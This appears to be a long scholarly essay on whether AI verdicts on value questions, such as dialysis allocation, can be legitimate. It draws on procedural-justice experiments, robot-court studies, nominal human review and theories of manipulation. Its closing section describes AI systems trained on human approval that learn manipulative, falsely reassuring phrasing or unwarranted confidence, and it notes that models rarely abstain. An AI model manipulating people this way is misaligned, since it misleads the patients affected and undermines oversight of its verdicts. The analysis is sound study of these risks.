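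The more binding a verdict is, the more accurate it must be to justify using it. Suppose that, compared with keeping the current practice, following the verdict does one unit of good if it is right and two units of harm if it is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, a final rule does more good than harm on average only if p > 2(1 − p), which means p must be above about 67%. If the verdict is a default and appeals prevent half of the harm, p need only be above 50%. If it is advice, and the board rejects three quarters of bad advice and follows all good advice, p need only be above about 33%. On these numbers, the guess of 66% would support using the verdict as advice or a default, but not quite as a final rule. If the true figure were 10%, the group shouldn't use it in any of these ways.

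Advice still carries risks. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) warns that language models rarely decline to choose between patients, and may nudge people towards a firm decision where they would otherwise hesitate. It recommends showing several plausible answers with their frequencies and letting the system abstain. The hospital group could tell its board whenever a verdict changes with the speaking order. It should also record how often the board rejects the advice. If the board never rejects it, the verdict is working as a final rule, and the group needs the evidence required for one.

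A default looks safer because people can challenge it, and Solum's requirement of participation doesn't apply to temporary decisions that aren't binding. But someone with kidney failure may die while an appeal is pending, so the group would have to treat patients in the meantime or decide appeals very quickly. Appeals also help only if patients use them. At the South African hospital, 58 of the 825 people refused dialysis appealed, and three succeeded, so appeals reversed about 0.4% of refusals. If 30% of the refusals in the invented case were wrong, appeals at that rate would correct only about one mistake in 80. The real rate may have been low because the committee made few mistakes under its guidelines, or because very ill patients were unable to fight the decision.

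Those appeals also reviewed individual cases. A patient who thinks that waiting time should count for more is objecting to the rule itself, so proof that the hospital applied it correctly doesn't help them. Abiri recommends remedies that can fix rules as well as outcomes. Here, that could mean reopening the debate with new arguments and a different judge whenever enough patients ask.

A final rule needs the most evidence, but the amount it needs also depends on whether patients can go elsewhere. The South African committee accepted two people from its lowest-priority group after they guaranteed they would move to private treatment. Most people there had no such option, since about 84% of the population relied almost entirely on the state for health care. If the invented hospital group is the only provider that most of its patients can afford, a final rule would coerce them about as much as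 a law would. The rule should then meet the standard we would set for a law, even if richer patients could easily leave.

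## Why people accept verdicts

Patients who lose out under a final rule may accept it or fight it, whatever philosophers conclude about its legitimacy. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people accept such decisions, and legal scholars have more recently run similar experiments with AI judges. The results concern perceived rather than moral legitimacy, but they give some idea of whether people judge procedures more like pure proceduralists or epistemic ones.

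The views lead to different predictions. If people judge like pure proceduralists, a fairer procedure should make them more willing to accept a verdict, even if they don't think it is more accurate. If they judge like epistemic proceduralists, their acceptance should depend on how accurate they think the procedure is in general, though they would still accept some verdicts they believe are wrong. If they hold something like the correctness theory, the procedure should stop mattering once they think they know the right answer.

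### A say that changes nothing

The fair process effect is people's tendency to accept an outcome more readily, even an unfavorable one, when they think the procedure was fair. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker first documented it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun 2005) reviews the research that followed and reports that the effect appears in courts, policing and workplaces, and in North America, Europe and Asia. Respectful treatment and voice, the chance to state one's case, are particularly important features of a procedure.

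People might value voice only because it gives them influence. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* with students doing a task for which an experimenter set the work goal. One group had no voice and was just told the goal. A second group could give their opinions before the experimenter set the goal. A third group could comment only after hearing the final goal.

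Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could not change the goal, but they still rated the procedure fairer than students who never spoke did. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of speaking on these ratings.

The benefit of speaking afterwards is hard to explain if people care only about accuracy, because comments on a final decision can't improve it. It looks more like the concern for respect that pure proceduralists emphasise, although most of them would also want people's opinions to count towards the decision. Solum requires that what people say be able to affect the result, and Waldron wants each opinion to have as much weight as equality allows, but the third group's opinions had none. The extra benefit of speaking beforehand fits either view, since the students may have wanted influence for its own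 sake or thought that a better-informed experimenter would set a better goal.

Thibaut and Walker also asked which procedures people think are fair. They described several ways to resolve a dispute, without labels such as "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority of American students chose the one in which an advocate for each side argues before a third party. Later studies found the same preference in European countries whose courts rely more on a judge's investigation, though people in Asian countries divided their support between this procedure and mediation.

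AI debate has a similar structure, but the people it affects usually have no control over how their case is presented. Thibaut and Walker thought this control was what made the procedure attractive to disputants, so people may not find AI debate as fair. Their experiments also give a reason not to treat perceived fairness as a sign of accuracy. The procedure people considered fairest, in which each side had its own representative, gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the available facts than a neutral investigator did.

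### When people think they know the answer

The fair process effect has a limit that matters a good deal for value questions. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, gave 136 students a newspaper report about a man on trial for murdering a young couple. The report came in twelve versions, which varied in three ways:

- Guilt: the defendant had boasted to friends about the murders, someone else had boasted about them, or people who knew the case were divided.
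- Procedure: the detective was honest about a weak tip when he applied for a search warrant, or he lied to get the warrant.
- Verdict: the jury convicted or acquitted.

When the students knew whether the defendant was guilty, they thought the outcome was fair if the verdict matched the facts and unfair if it did not. Whether the detective had lied made no detectable difference. Overall, the match between guilt and verdict accounted for 41% of the variation in how fair the outcome seemed, and the procedure accounted for about 3%.

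Procedure seemed to matter only when the defendant's guilt was unclear. In that case, the students rated the outcome at 1.04 after the proper procedure and −0.41 after the improper one, on a scale from −4 to +4. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but a second experiment, with 123 students, found a similar pattern with a much worse violation. The defendant was either executed after a proper trial or shot dead by a victim's father on the way into court. When his guilt was unclear, the students rated his death as fairer after a trial (0.35) than after the shooting (−1.29). When they knew he was guilty, or knew he was innocent, the difference was not significant in either case.

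About eleven students read each version in the first experiment and about twenty in the second, so a small effect of procedure could easily have gone undetected. Still, the results suggest that people use a fair procedure as a substitute for knowing the answer. Skitka and Houston describe it as a heuristic that people use when they have nothing better.

The experiments leave open whether people agree with Estlund, who thinks the jailer must hold a properly convicted prisoner even if the jury was wrong. These students saw no fairness in such a conviction, which seems to count against both kinds of proceduralism. But they rated only how fair the outcome was, and nobody asked them whether the jailer should release the prisoner. Someone can consistently call a conviction unfair and still think that officials must respect it until a court overturns it, which is roughly what Estlund recommends.

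One detail of the first experiment slightly favours the pure view. The judge excluded the evidence from the search in the proper trial, but the jury saw it in the improper one. A reader who cared only about accuracy would have had some reason to prefer the improper trial, since its jury had more evidence. Yet when guilt was unclear, readers leaned towards the proper trial. They may have objected to the detective's conduct in itself, although a detective who lies about a warrant might lie about other things, which would make the trial less accurate.

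When a defendant's guilt is unclear, people judge the verdict by its procedure. They may not do this for a verdict on immigration policy, because they can feel certain which policy is better even though nobody has inside knowledge about it. Skitka and Houston use the term "moral mandate" for a strong position that expresses someone's core moral values, such as a firm stance on abortion. They predict that a moral mandate will override procedure just as knowledge of a defendant's guilt does.

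Skitka and Mullen studied reactions to a real dispute over Elián González, a five-year-old whose mother drowned while bringing him from Cuba to the United States. His relatives in Miami wanted to keep him, and his father wanted him back in Cuba. American officials eventually took him from the relatives by force, and he went home with his father. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a national sample several weeks before the raid, just after it, and on the day he left. How strongly people had felt about the right outcome best predicted whether they later accepted the decision and thought the authorities had acted fairly. How fair they had considered the authorities before the raid did not significantly improve the prediction.

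If this holds for AI verdicts, a fair debate will do most to persuade people who had no firm view of the question. People who are certain that keeping families apart is wrong need a reason to accept the verdict more than anyone, but they are the least likely to find one in a fair procedure.

When people are sure what the verdict should be, the actual verdict also affects how they judge the procedure. In the murder trial, students rated the process at 1.66 when the jury acquitted an innocent man and −2.21 when it convicted him. The verdict made no difference to these ratings when the defendant's guilt was unclear. So asking the winners or losers of an AI debate whether it was fair is a poor way to find out. A government that wanted a useful answer would have to ask both sides about the protocol before they knew the verdict.

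### A day in robot court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on how people perceive AI judges. Americans read about a man who was denied a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and with reasoning that an outsider could or could not follow. In the algorithm's hearings, the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The first experiment had 1,710 participants. The second had 5,086, who all read the bail case.

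Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Outsiders can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The experiments found no significant difference between how much a hearing raised an algorithm's fairness ratings and how much it raised a human judge's. The same was true of reasoning that people could follow. In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". When the human judge also offered both, the human's full advantage returned. The practical argument for offsetting is that a court might be able to afford hearings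 before an AI judge when it couldn't afford them before a human one.

The kind of reasons given also matters. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about three decisions by public authorities. In one, an Afghan asylum seeker living in Cologne asks to move to Hamburg to be near his sister. Some participants saw only the decision. Others also read that it followed the "applicable regulations", what the criteria were, or how the criteria applied to this person. Reasons about the individual case raised perceived fairness more than abstract ones. They also raised it more for automated decisions than for human ones, in some cases enough to effectively close the gap between the two.

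This would be hard to reproduce in a debate about immigration policy. The transcript might contain reasons why the country should admit more workers, but nothing about the man's sister. Officials who apply the policy would have to explain what it means for him, and he might reasonably find their explanation irrelevant if his complaint is about the policy itself.

### Is it really about accuracy?

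The robot-court experiments also tried to find out why people prefer human judges. After rating fairness, participants in the second experiment estimated how often the judge was right. They also rated how far the judge had considered all the facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to be heard. Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29.3% of the gap in fairness ratings, thoroughness 27.3%, understanding 12.0%, and voice 2.0%.

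People appear to be epistemic proceduralists, at least when they compare humans with machines. They seem to think human judges are fairer largely because they expect humans to make better decisions. If so, evidence that an AI judge is more accurate could shrink the gap in perceived fairness or even reverse it, as Chen and colleagues suggest it might where someone can check the right answer.

But the figures support this reading less firmly than they seem to. Human and AI judges held hearings equally often in the experiment, so voice could explain little of the difference between them (2.0%), even though a hearing raised ratings by about 0.3 points. Thoroughness could support either kind of proceduralism. Considering every fact makes a judge more likely to be right, but it is also a way of taking the person seriously, which a pure proceduralist would value whether or not it improved the decision.

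It is also unclear which belief came first. Participants rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, and someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge may have rated it lower on both. Skitka and Houston's students changed their view of a procedure to fit their reaction to its result. In surveys that MacCoun describes, people thought the traditional twelve-person jury was fairer than the alternatives and also more accurate, thorough and representative. When people hold several favourable beliefs at once, it is hard to tell which one led to the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on a strong assumption that nobody can verify.

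Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and varied how much of the decision was left to a machine. People again rated the fully automated procedure the least fair, and differences in perceived accuracy partly explained this. People may also have other objections to an AI judge, and which ones come to mind may depend on the setting.

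Neither epistemic nor pure proceduralism fully describes how people judge verdicts. People value being heard even when it can't improve the decision, which an interest in accuracy can't explain. They also seem to count expected mistakes against a procedure, which strict pure proceduralism rules out. When they are sure of the answer, they pay little attention to the procedure. An epistemic proceduralist who also cares about fairness comes closest to this mixture, but would give the procedure more weight in those cases.

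When an AI gives verdicts on values, doubts about its accuracy could be the hardest part of people's distrust to remove. A court could publish how often people released by an algorithm failed to return for trial, but not how often an AI judge was right about the importance of family life. The gap might therefore be larger on questions that involve values, and the first experiment offers a rough test. The camera case depended on two facts, whether there was a smudge and whether it spoiled the photographs, while the sentencing case required someone to weigh the crime against the defendant's history and circumstances. The gap was about 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the sentence. This difference was not statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise, and the true gap for sentencing could have been anywhere from somewhat smaller than the gap for the camera to around 0.65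 points larger.

### Adding a human

One possible remedy for distrust of AI judges is to have a human check the verdict. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration cases. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. On average, adding the human reviewer removed the fairness gap completely, even when the review was minimal.

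Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a smaller study, an online experiment with 264 people reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Decisions by AI judges seemed less fair to participants than human ones, while decisions that combined a human with an AI seemed about as fair.

A minimal review may change hardly any verdicts. Suppose an AI judge gets 20 of every 100 cases wrong. A careful reviewer who catches half of these mistakes and adds none leaves 10 wrong verdicts, while a reviewer who glances at each file and catches one mistake leaves 19. If people rate the two arrangements as equally fair, their ratings don't reflect the 9 extra wrong verdicts.

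Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", the use of nominal human oversight to make a flawed algorithmic process appear legitimate. Whether or not it amounts to manipulation, it would clearly give people a false sense of protection. A hospital group could have a doctor sign each AI verdict on dialysis, and the signature might win patients' acceptance without improving the decisions.

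Even when people have a real say in a decision, they don't always improve it. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but that their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. This is a reason to measure how human reviewers affect decisions instead of assuming that they help.

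People may care how much the human does, even if they accept a minimal role. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that a minimal human role made a procedure seem as fair as leaving everything to a human, but a larger role alongside the machine made it seem fairer still. People who read that a human briefly reviewed a decision may also assume that the reviewer would notice anything badly wrong, which would be a mistaken belief about accuracy rather than indifference to it. Or they may want someone answerable for the decision, and even a brief review by a person with the final say partly provides that. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

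The averages also hide differences between groups. Adding a human reviewer removed the whole gap among white and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals. A seminar notice, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, describes an experiment from this research in which the gap was smaller among Black participants to begin with, possibly because people who have less confidence in human judges expect to lose less when an algorithm replaces them and to gain less when a human checks it. The results don't establish this explanation, but they show why a good average rating would not satisfy Estlund, since a procedure can do well on average while a minority has a reasonable objection to it.

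### Readers and litigants

The robot-court experiments and their successors are limited because the participants were reading about somebody else's case. A person who loses a real case has a stake in the outcome and usually a firm opinion about what it should have been. In Skitka and Houston's terms, such a person may be closer to someone who knows that the defendant is innocent than to an outsider who can't tell, so the procedure could matter less to them than to a reader.

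We also don't know whether a half-point difference in ratings on a seven-point scale would lead anyone to appeal, protest or ignore a ruling, or how ratings would change with experience. A hearing before a computer may seem fair to people who read a short description of it but insulting to people who go through one, especially if they later learn that hearings never change the result.

The evidence about human procedures is better, because researchers have studied people with something to lose. In the 1980s, New Jersey sent smaller car accident claims to an informal arbitration hearing to keep them out of court. MacCoun recounts that the hearings mainly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. In surveys, litigants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down. Their choice of a hearing over a settlement makes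 it less likely that they said this only to sound like good sports.

Another study covered litigants in nine American states whose cases went to arbitration in federal court. They could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Acceptance was more closely associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (standardised coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). These were real decisions with money at stake, which suggests that the fair process effect extends beyond made-up cases.

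Even so, the study's evidence is weaker than it first appears. The study did not randomly assign litigants to fair and unfair procedures, and those who were pleased with an award may have remembered the hearing more favorably. The size of an award is also a poor measure of whether the litigant thought it was right, since $10,000 may delight one person and outrage another. And litigants could refuse the award, so the study shows why people accept an offer, which may differ from why they comply with a verdict they can't refuse.

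The same design would work for AI judges. A court could randomly assign small claims to a human arbitrator, an AI arbitrator, or an AI arbitrator with a human reviewer, let everyone reject the result and go to trial, and count how many do. To learn how strong moral convictions affect acceptance, it would need to ask litigants beforehand how sure they were of the right outcome. It would also have to make rejection cheap, because people often accept a decision they consider unfair when fighting it would cost more than they could hope to win.

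## When winning acceptance is manipulation

Research on why people accept verdicts is as useful to those who only want fewer complaints as to those who want a better procedure. A hospital group that uses AI to decide who gets dialysis could apply this research by letting refused patients speak, sending each of them a personal letter and having a doctor sign every verdict. Fewer patients would probably appeal. Whether the group would be treating patients well or manipulating them depends on what these features do and why they work.

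### What manipulation is

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but disagree about how to define it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, because patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that guilt trips and nagging also seem manipulative, although the target usually knows what is going on.

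In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle focuses on mistakes instead. On this account, beliefs ought to be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false suspicions. The account covers tricks done in plain sight, but it may miss cases like a teenager nagging a parent into giving in, since the parent may not be mistaken about anything. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to count giving in against one's better judgment as a mistake.

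Michael Klenk thinks someone can manipulate people without intending them to make a mistake. It is enough to influence them without caring whether the method helps them see good reasons. This matters for institutions, which often keep a practice because it works and don't ask why it works.

A narrow working definition of manipulation is enough for AI verdicts. An authority manipulates people into accepting a verdict if they accept it because they are mistaken about the procedure, and the authority either intends the mistake or takes no care to avoid it. This definition excludes pressure, such as making appeals so expensive that people give up, which is objectionable for other reasons. It also doesn't require harm, so a hospital that tricks a patient into accepting a correct verdict has still manipulated the patient.

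### The charge

We can now state the charge against a reassuring feature of a procedure, such as a hearing or a signature:

1. An authority adds the feature because it makes people more willing to accept verdicts.
2. The feature makes the procedure neither fairer nor more accurate.
3. People accept the verdicts because they take the feature as a sign that the procedure is fairer or more accurate.
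4. So their acceptance rests on a false belief.
5. The authority exploits this belief, or doesn't care whether people hold it.
6. So the authority is manipulating them.

The authority's motive alone does not make winning acceptance manipulative. A hospital might introduce appeals only to keep patients quiet, but if the appeals correct errors, patients who trust the procedure more because of them are not mistaken.

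The second step is too strict. MacCoun mentions a report that Robert Mugabe, then Zimbabwe's ruler, was letting opposition candidates campaign with little police interference while apparently planning to rig the election. The freedom to campaign was a real improvement, but anyone who took it as a sign of a fair election was mistaken. The charge should apply whenever a feature improves a procedure much less than people think it does.

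Every procedure has to look like something, but it doesn't follow that an authority does no harm by choosing the look people find most reassuring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. The passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't make it acceptable for one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door.

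### From the empty courtroom to the lottery

The charge of manipulation only partly applies to letting people comment after a decision is final. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, nobody lied to the students who commented on a goal that was already final, yet MacCoun reports that they felt more control than students who never spoke. That sense of control looks like an illusion. The researchers warned that such an illusion could make a patently unfair procedure seem fair, and they expected it to be more common where decision makers hide that comments change nothing. But the students may also have valued being heard, which involves no mistake. A hospital isn't manipulating anyone if it invites comments, says plainly that the decision is final, and uses what it hears to revise next year's rules.

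One of MacCoun's collaborators saw a more troubling case. The lawyers in a civil case had agreed on a settlement without their clients in the room, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that the plaintiff would refuse it because she wanted a court to hear her. The judge, wearing his robe, then met her in an otherwise empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. Afterwards she agreed to settle.

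The judge evidently staged this to get her agreement, and nothing in the account suggests her story could have improved the terms. We don't know what she believed. If she thought she was giving evidence the judge would weigh, he manipulated her. If she knew that the lawyers had fixed the terms and that she could still insist on a trial, she may simply have wanted a judge to listen to her, which he did. The robe and the witness chair suggested a real hearing, so the judge should at least have told her it wasn't one.

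MacCoun also describes an insurance executive who asked how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest the company's decisions. The motive is explicit, and added formality would not improve the company's assessment of a claim.

Nominal human review, which closed the average fairness gap in the hybrid-court experiments, is a good example of manipulation. If people accept a decision because they believe a doctor or judge would catch serious mistakes, but the reviewer only glances at each file, their acceptance rests on a false belief. Abiri calls similar practices, such as consultations that give people no real voice, "legitimacy-washing". But if patients mainly want someone answerable for the decision, and the doctor who signs really has to defend it, the signature has some value even when the doctor rarely changes anything.

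The hospital could test its review by planting errors in some practice files, such as a wrong test result or a misapplied rule, and counting how many the doctors catch. This would be more informative than counting how often the doctors make changes, since a low rate might only mean that the AI makes few mistakes. The test would not measure the doctors' judgment of values, but a doctor who misses most of the planted errors is not protecting patients. If the hospital never checked and kept advertising the review, it would be manipulating patients through carelessness.

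Now suppose the hospital group abandons the debate, announces how a lottery will work, and draws 250 names from its 1,000 patients in public. It chooses a lottery for much the same reason the judge put on his robe, to make people accept the result more readily. The lottery is also no better than chance at selecting the patients who ought to get a place.

Yet the group manipulates nobody, because the third step fails. Patients don't credit the draw with accuracy or fairness that it lacks. They know that each of them has a 25% chance and that the draw ignores how much anyone would benefit. If they accept the result because everyone had the same chance, their reason is true. Any who think a lottery is a terrible way to allocate dialysis are objecting to the rule, not claiming that they were deceived. If managers had secretly removed the most expensive patients before the draw, the charge of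 manipulation would apply again.

So a hospital can honestly win acceptance for a procedure with no accuracy at all, such as the lottery. But it would be manipulating patients if it implied that the AI debate was almost always right, even if the debate was more accurate than the lottery.

### The critics of fair process

Some scholars worry more broadly that fair procedures create "false consciousness", a Marxist term for how political and market institutions supposedly keep workers from seeing what capitalism is really like. In 1985 R. L. Cohen applied the idea to companies that let employees take part in some decisions. Cohen argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, limited participation may be a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment."

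Haney (1991), in *Fourteenth Amendment and Symbolic Legality*, places the American constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection at the centre of "symbolic legality", his term for the core of a society's beliefs about law and justice. According to MacCoun's summary, Haney argues that a preoccupation with due process keeps Americans from confronting large and lasting inequalities.

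Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, directs the complaint at the researchers. Fox had earlier described a "legitimacy trap", in which psychologists assume they should help authorities seem more legitimate so that people will obey them. Researchers who study how to close the fairness gap between human and AI judges could fall into this trap too, since it is easy to assume that closing the gap would be good, when people's distrust may be justified.

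These critics can make their case even if nobody is wrong about the procedure. Suppose everyone knows that an AI debate gave two immigration policies equal turns before an impartial judge, but both policies treat refugees unfairly. Arguments about whether the debate was fair could then distract the public from the refugees. On Noggle's account, attention can go wrong as well as belief, so this could still be manipulation, but only if someone directs the public's attention away from what matters. If no one does, nobody is to blame for the distraction, and the remedy is to let people change the question.

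Defenders of fair process can reply that respectful treatment has value in itself. According to *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, people infer from how legal authorities treat them how those authorities regard them and the groups they belong to. People can care about this without mistaking courtesy for accuracy. But the treatment has to reflect real respect. An official who is polite only to reduce complaints gives a false impression of respect, and an AI judge's politeness mostly reflects how its developers trained it.

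Another reply is that peace matters. MacCoun says that fair process promotes cooperation among people whose interests conflict when there is not enough for everyone, as with the dialysis patients. He adds that many psychologists regard adjusting to what one can't change as part of mental health. These are good reasons to make procedures fair, but weaker reasons to make them merely look fair, because a patient who could win an appeal gains nothing from being at peace with a mistaken refusal.

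Keeping the peace might still sometimes justify manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one view, the manipulation is a real wrong, but the lives saved outweigh it. If so, getting the same result honestly would still be better. A hospital that could keep the peace with an open lottery would therefore have little excuse for using a sham review instead.

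Scholars should also be slow to call people deceived. MacCoun notes that doing so can seem elitist, and it is not obvious which of people's opinions a scholar should treat as authentic. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people who didn't yet know the outcome preferred the procedures they expected to serve them best, whereas people who knew it judged procedures by how well they had been treated. The later opinion might be a way of coming to terms with a loss, or people might have learned from experience that treatment mattered more to them than they had expected.

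MacCoun suggests that researchers can get around this problem by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works, which doesn't require deciding which outcomes are just. If patients think doctors change one AI verdict in five, but according to the records doctors change one in a hundred, the patients are mistaken about the procedure.

### What acceptance is evidence of

Neither kind of proceduralist thinks perceived legitimacy is enough to make a verdict legitimate. If people accept a procedure because they misunderstand how it works, their acceptance is little evidence of whether it meets Estlund's conditions of general acceptability and accuracy. Pure proceduralists require that people actually have a say, not just that they believe they do. Abiri, who studies perceived legitimacy, cites research showing how much it can differ from moral legitimacy. In that research, legal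 form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made government policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even when the policy was censorship of online speech.

Acceptance can still be evidence that a procedure is legitimate. People who took part often know whether anyone answered their objections, and pure proceduralists count answering objections as part of fairness. Epistemic proceduralists can learn more from informed refusal than from acceptance. If most members of one community understand a procedure and still reject it, they may have found a qualified objection that everyone else missed.

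How much we can learn from acceptance depends on how easily a bad procedure could have won it. Suppose most people would accept 90% of fair procedures and, because of reassuring features, 80% of unfair ones. If we start out thinking a procedure is equally likely to be fair or unfair, learning that most people accept it raises the probability that it is fair only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If people understood the procedures well enough to accept only 30% of the unfair ones, their acceptance would raise it to 75%. So by manipulating people, the authority also loses a way to find out whether its procedure is any good.

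### A disclosure test

This suggests a test. Would people still accept the verdict if they fully understood how the procedure works and how little anyone knows about its accuracy? The hospital group with the AI debate might tell its patients that:

- patients had no say in the question, the rules of the debate or the choice of judge;
- the debate agreed with a panel of patients, doctors and ethicists on 70 of 100 settled cases;
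- nobody knows how often it is right about disputed cases, and changing the speaking order changed its verdict in 20 of 100;
- a doctor spends about a minute on each verdict and changed three of the last 1,000;
- the group added the doctor's signature partly because people accept signed verdicts more readily.

The group could give this notice to half of its patients, chosen at random, and an ordinary leaflet to the rest. If 70% of those given the leaflet accepted the procedure but only 45% of those given the notice did, then at least a quarter of the patients would accept it only if they didn't know what was in the notice.

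The open lottery should pass easily, because announcing how it works already discloses nearly everything. But the students' illusion of control over a final decision suggests that telling people something may not be enough. A proper test would have to check that people had taken in the information, for instance by asking patients how likely a comment was to change the result.

The wording of the notice could also influence people. "Agreed on 70 of 100" may sound better than "disagreed on 30 of 100", so the group should try both. It should be equally frank about the alternatives, since patients might also lose confidence in the doctors who decide now if they learned how those doctors do it. Abiri warns that disclosing problems without offering a way to fix them can reduce trust. So a fall in acceptance doesn't prove manipulation. The hospital might have taken reasonable care to inform people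 and failed, or the notice might have alarmed them more than the facts justified.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a verdict is legitimate either. Patients may knowingly accept a bad decision procedure because they can't afford treatment elsewhere. Fields (2026), in *Police Reform as System Justification*, describes a theory on which disadvantaged people may rationalise arrangements they know to be unfair, because a predictable system makes them less anxious. Disclosure would not change these people's minds, since nobody had deceived them. A high average could also hide a minority with a good objection. And although a notice can warn that the AI may be biased, it can't describe a bias that nobody has detected.

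The test is most useful to an authority deciding whether it may cite people's acceptance in its own defence. If people stop accepting the verdict once they understand the procedure, their acceptance never supported it. If their acceptance survives that understanding, and they had a real alternative, it is some evidence that the procedure is acceptable to them, but not that its verdicts are right.

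### Systems that learn what people accept

The danger increases when developers train debaters on human approval, because training then reinforces whatever persuades the human judge, which may be a sound argument or a confident tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler system that tries different versions of a website and keeps whichever gets more people to buy something or vote for a candidate. Such a system could settle on methods we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them, even if nobody intended it.

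Philosophers disagree about whether a system without human intentions can manipulate anyone. That question can stay open here because the working definition also covers carelessness. Developers who reward a system for winning approval and never check how it does so take no care to avoid leading people into mistakes, so they are responsible for the manipulation whether or not the system intends anything.

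Debate offers some protection, mainly to the judge, because a debater gains by exposing its opponent's tricks. But no opponent checks the letter that explains the verdict to a patient who has lost. If the hospital trained a system on how satisfied patients were with these letters, it might learn to write that the hospital had carefully considered their circumstances, whether or not those circumstances had affected the verdict. Like the judge's robe, such a phrase would encourage acceptance without showing that the verdict was right, and the system could choose a different phrase for each patient. Rewarding good arguments instead of satisfaction would not completely solve this, since the model in the self-judged tournament learned to sound more certain without judging any better.

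These effects are also harder to disclose, because the hospital might not know which phrases were winning people over, whereas the judge knew why he had put on his robe. The hospital could at least tell patients that it had trained the system on their approval. It could also send some of them a plain statement of the verdict by an independent writer and see whether they accepted it as readily.

The disclosure test could fail in the same way. If developers rewarded a system for acceptance after disclosure, it might learn to write notices that people read, believe they understand and find reassuring. The hospital would then not know what a high score on the test meant. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the test results out of training, and someone with nothing to gain from patients' acceptance would have to write the notice.
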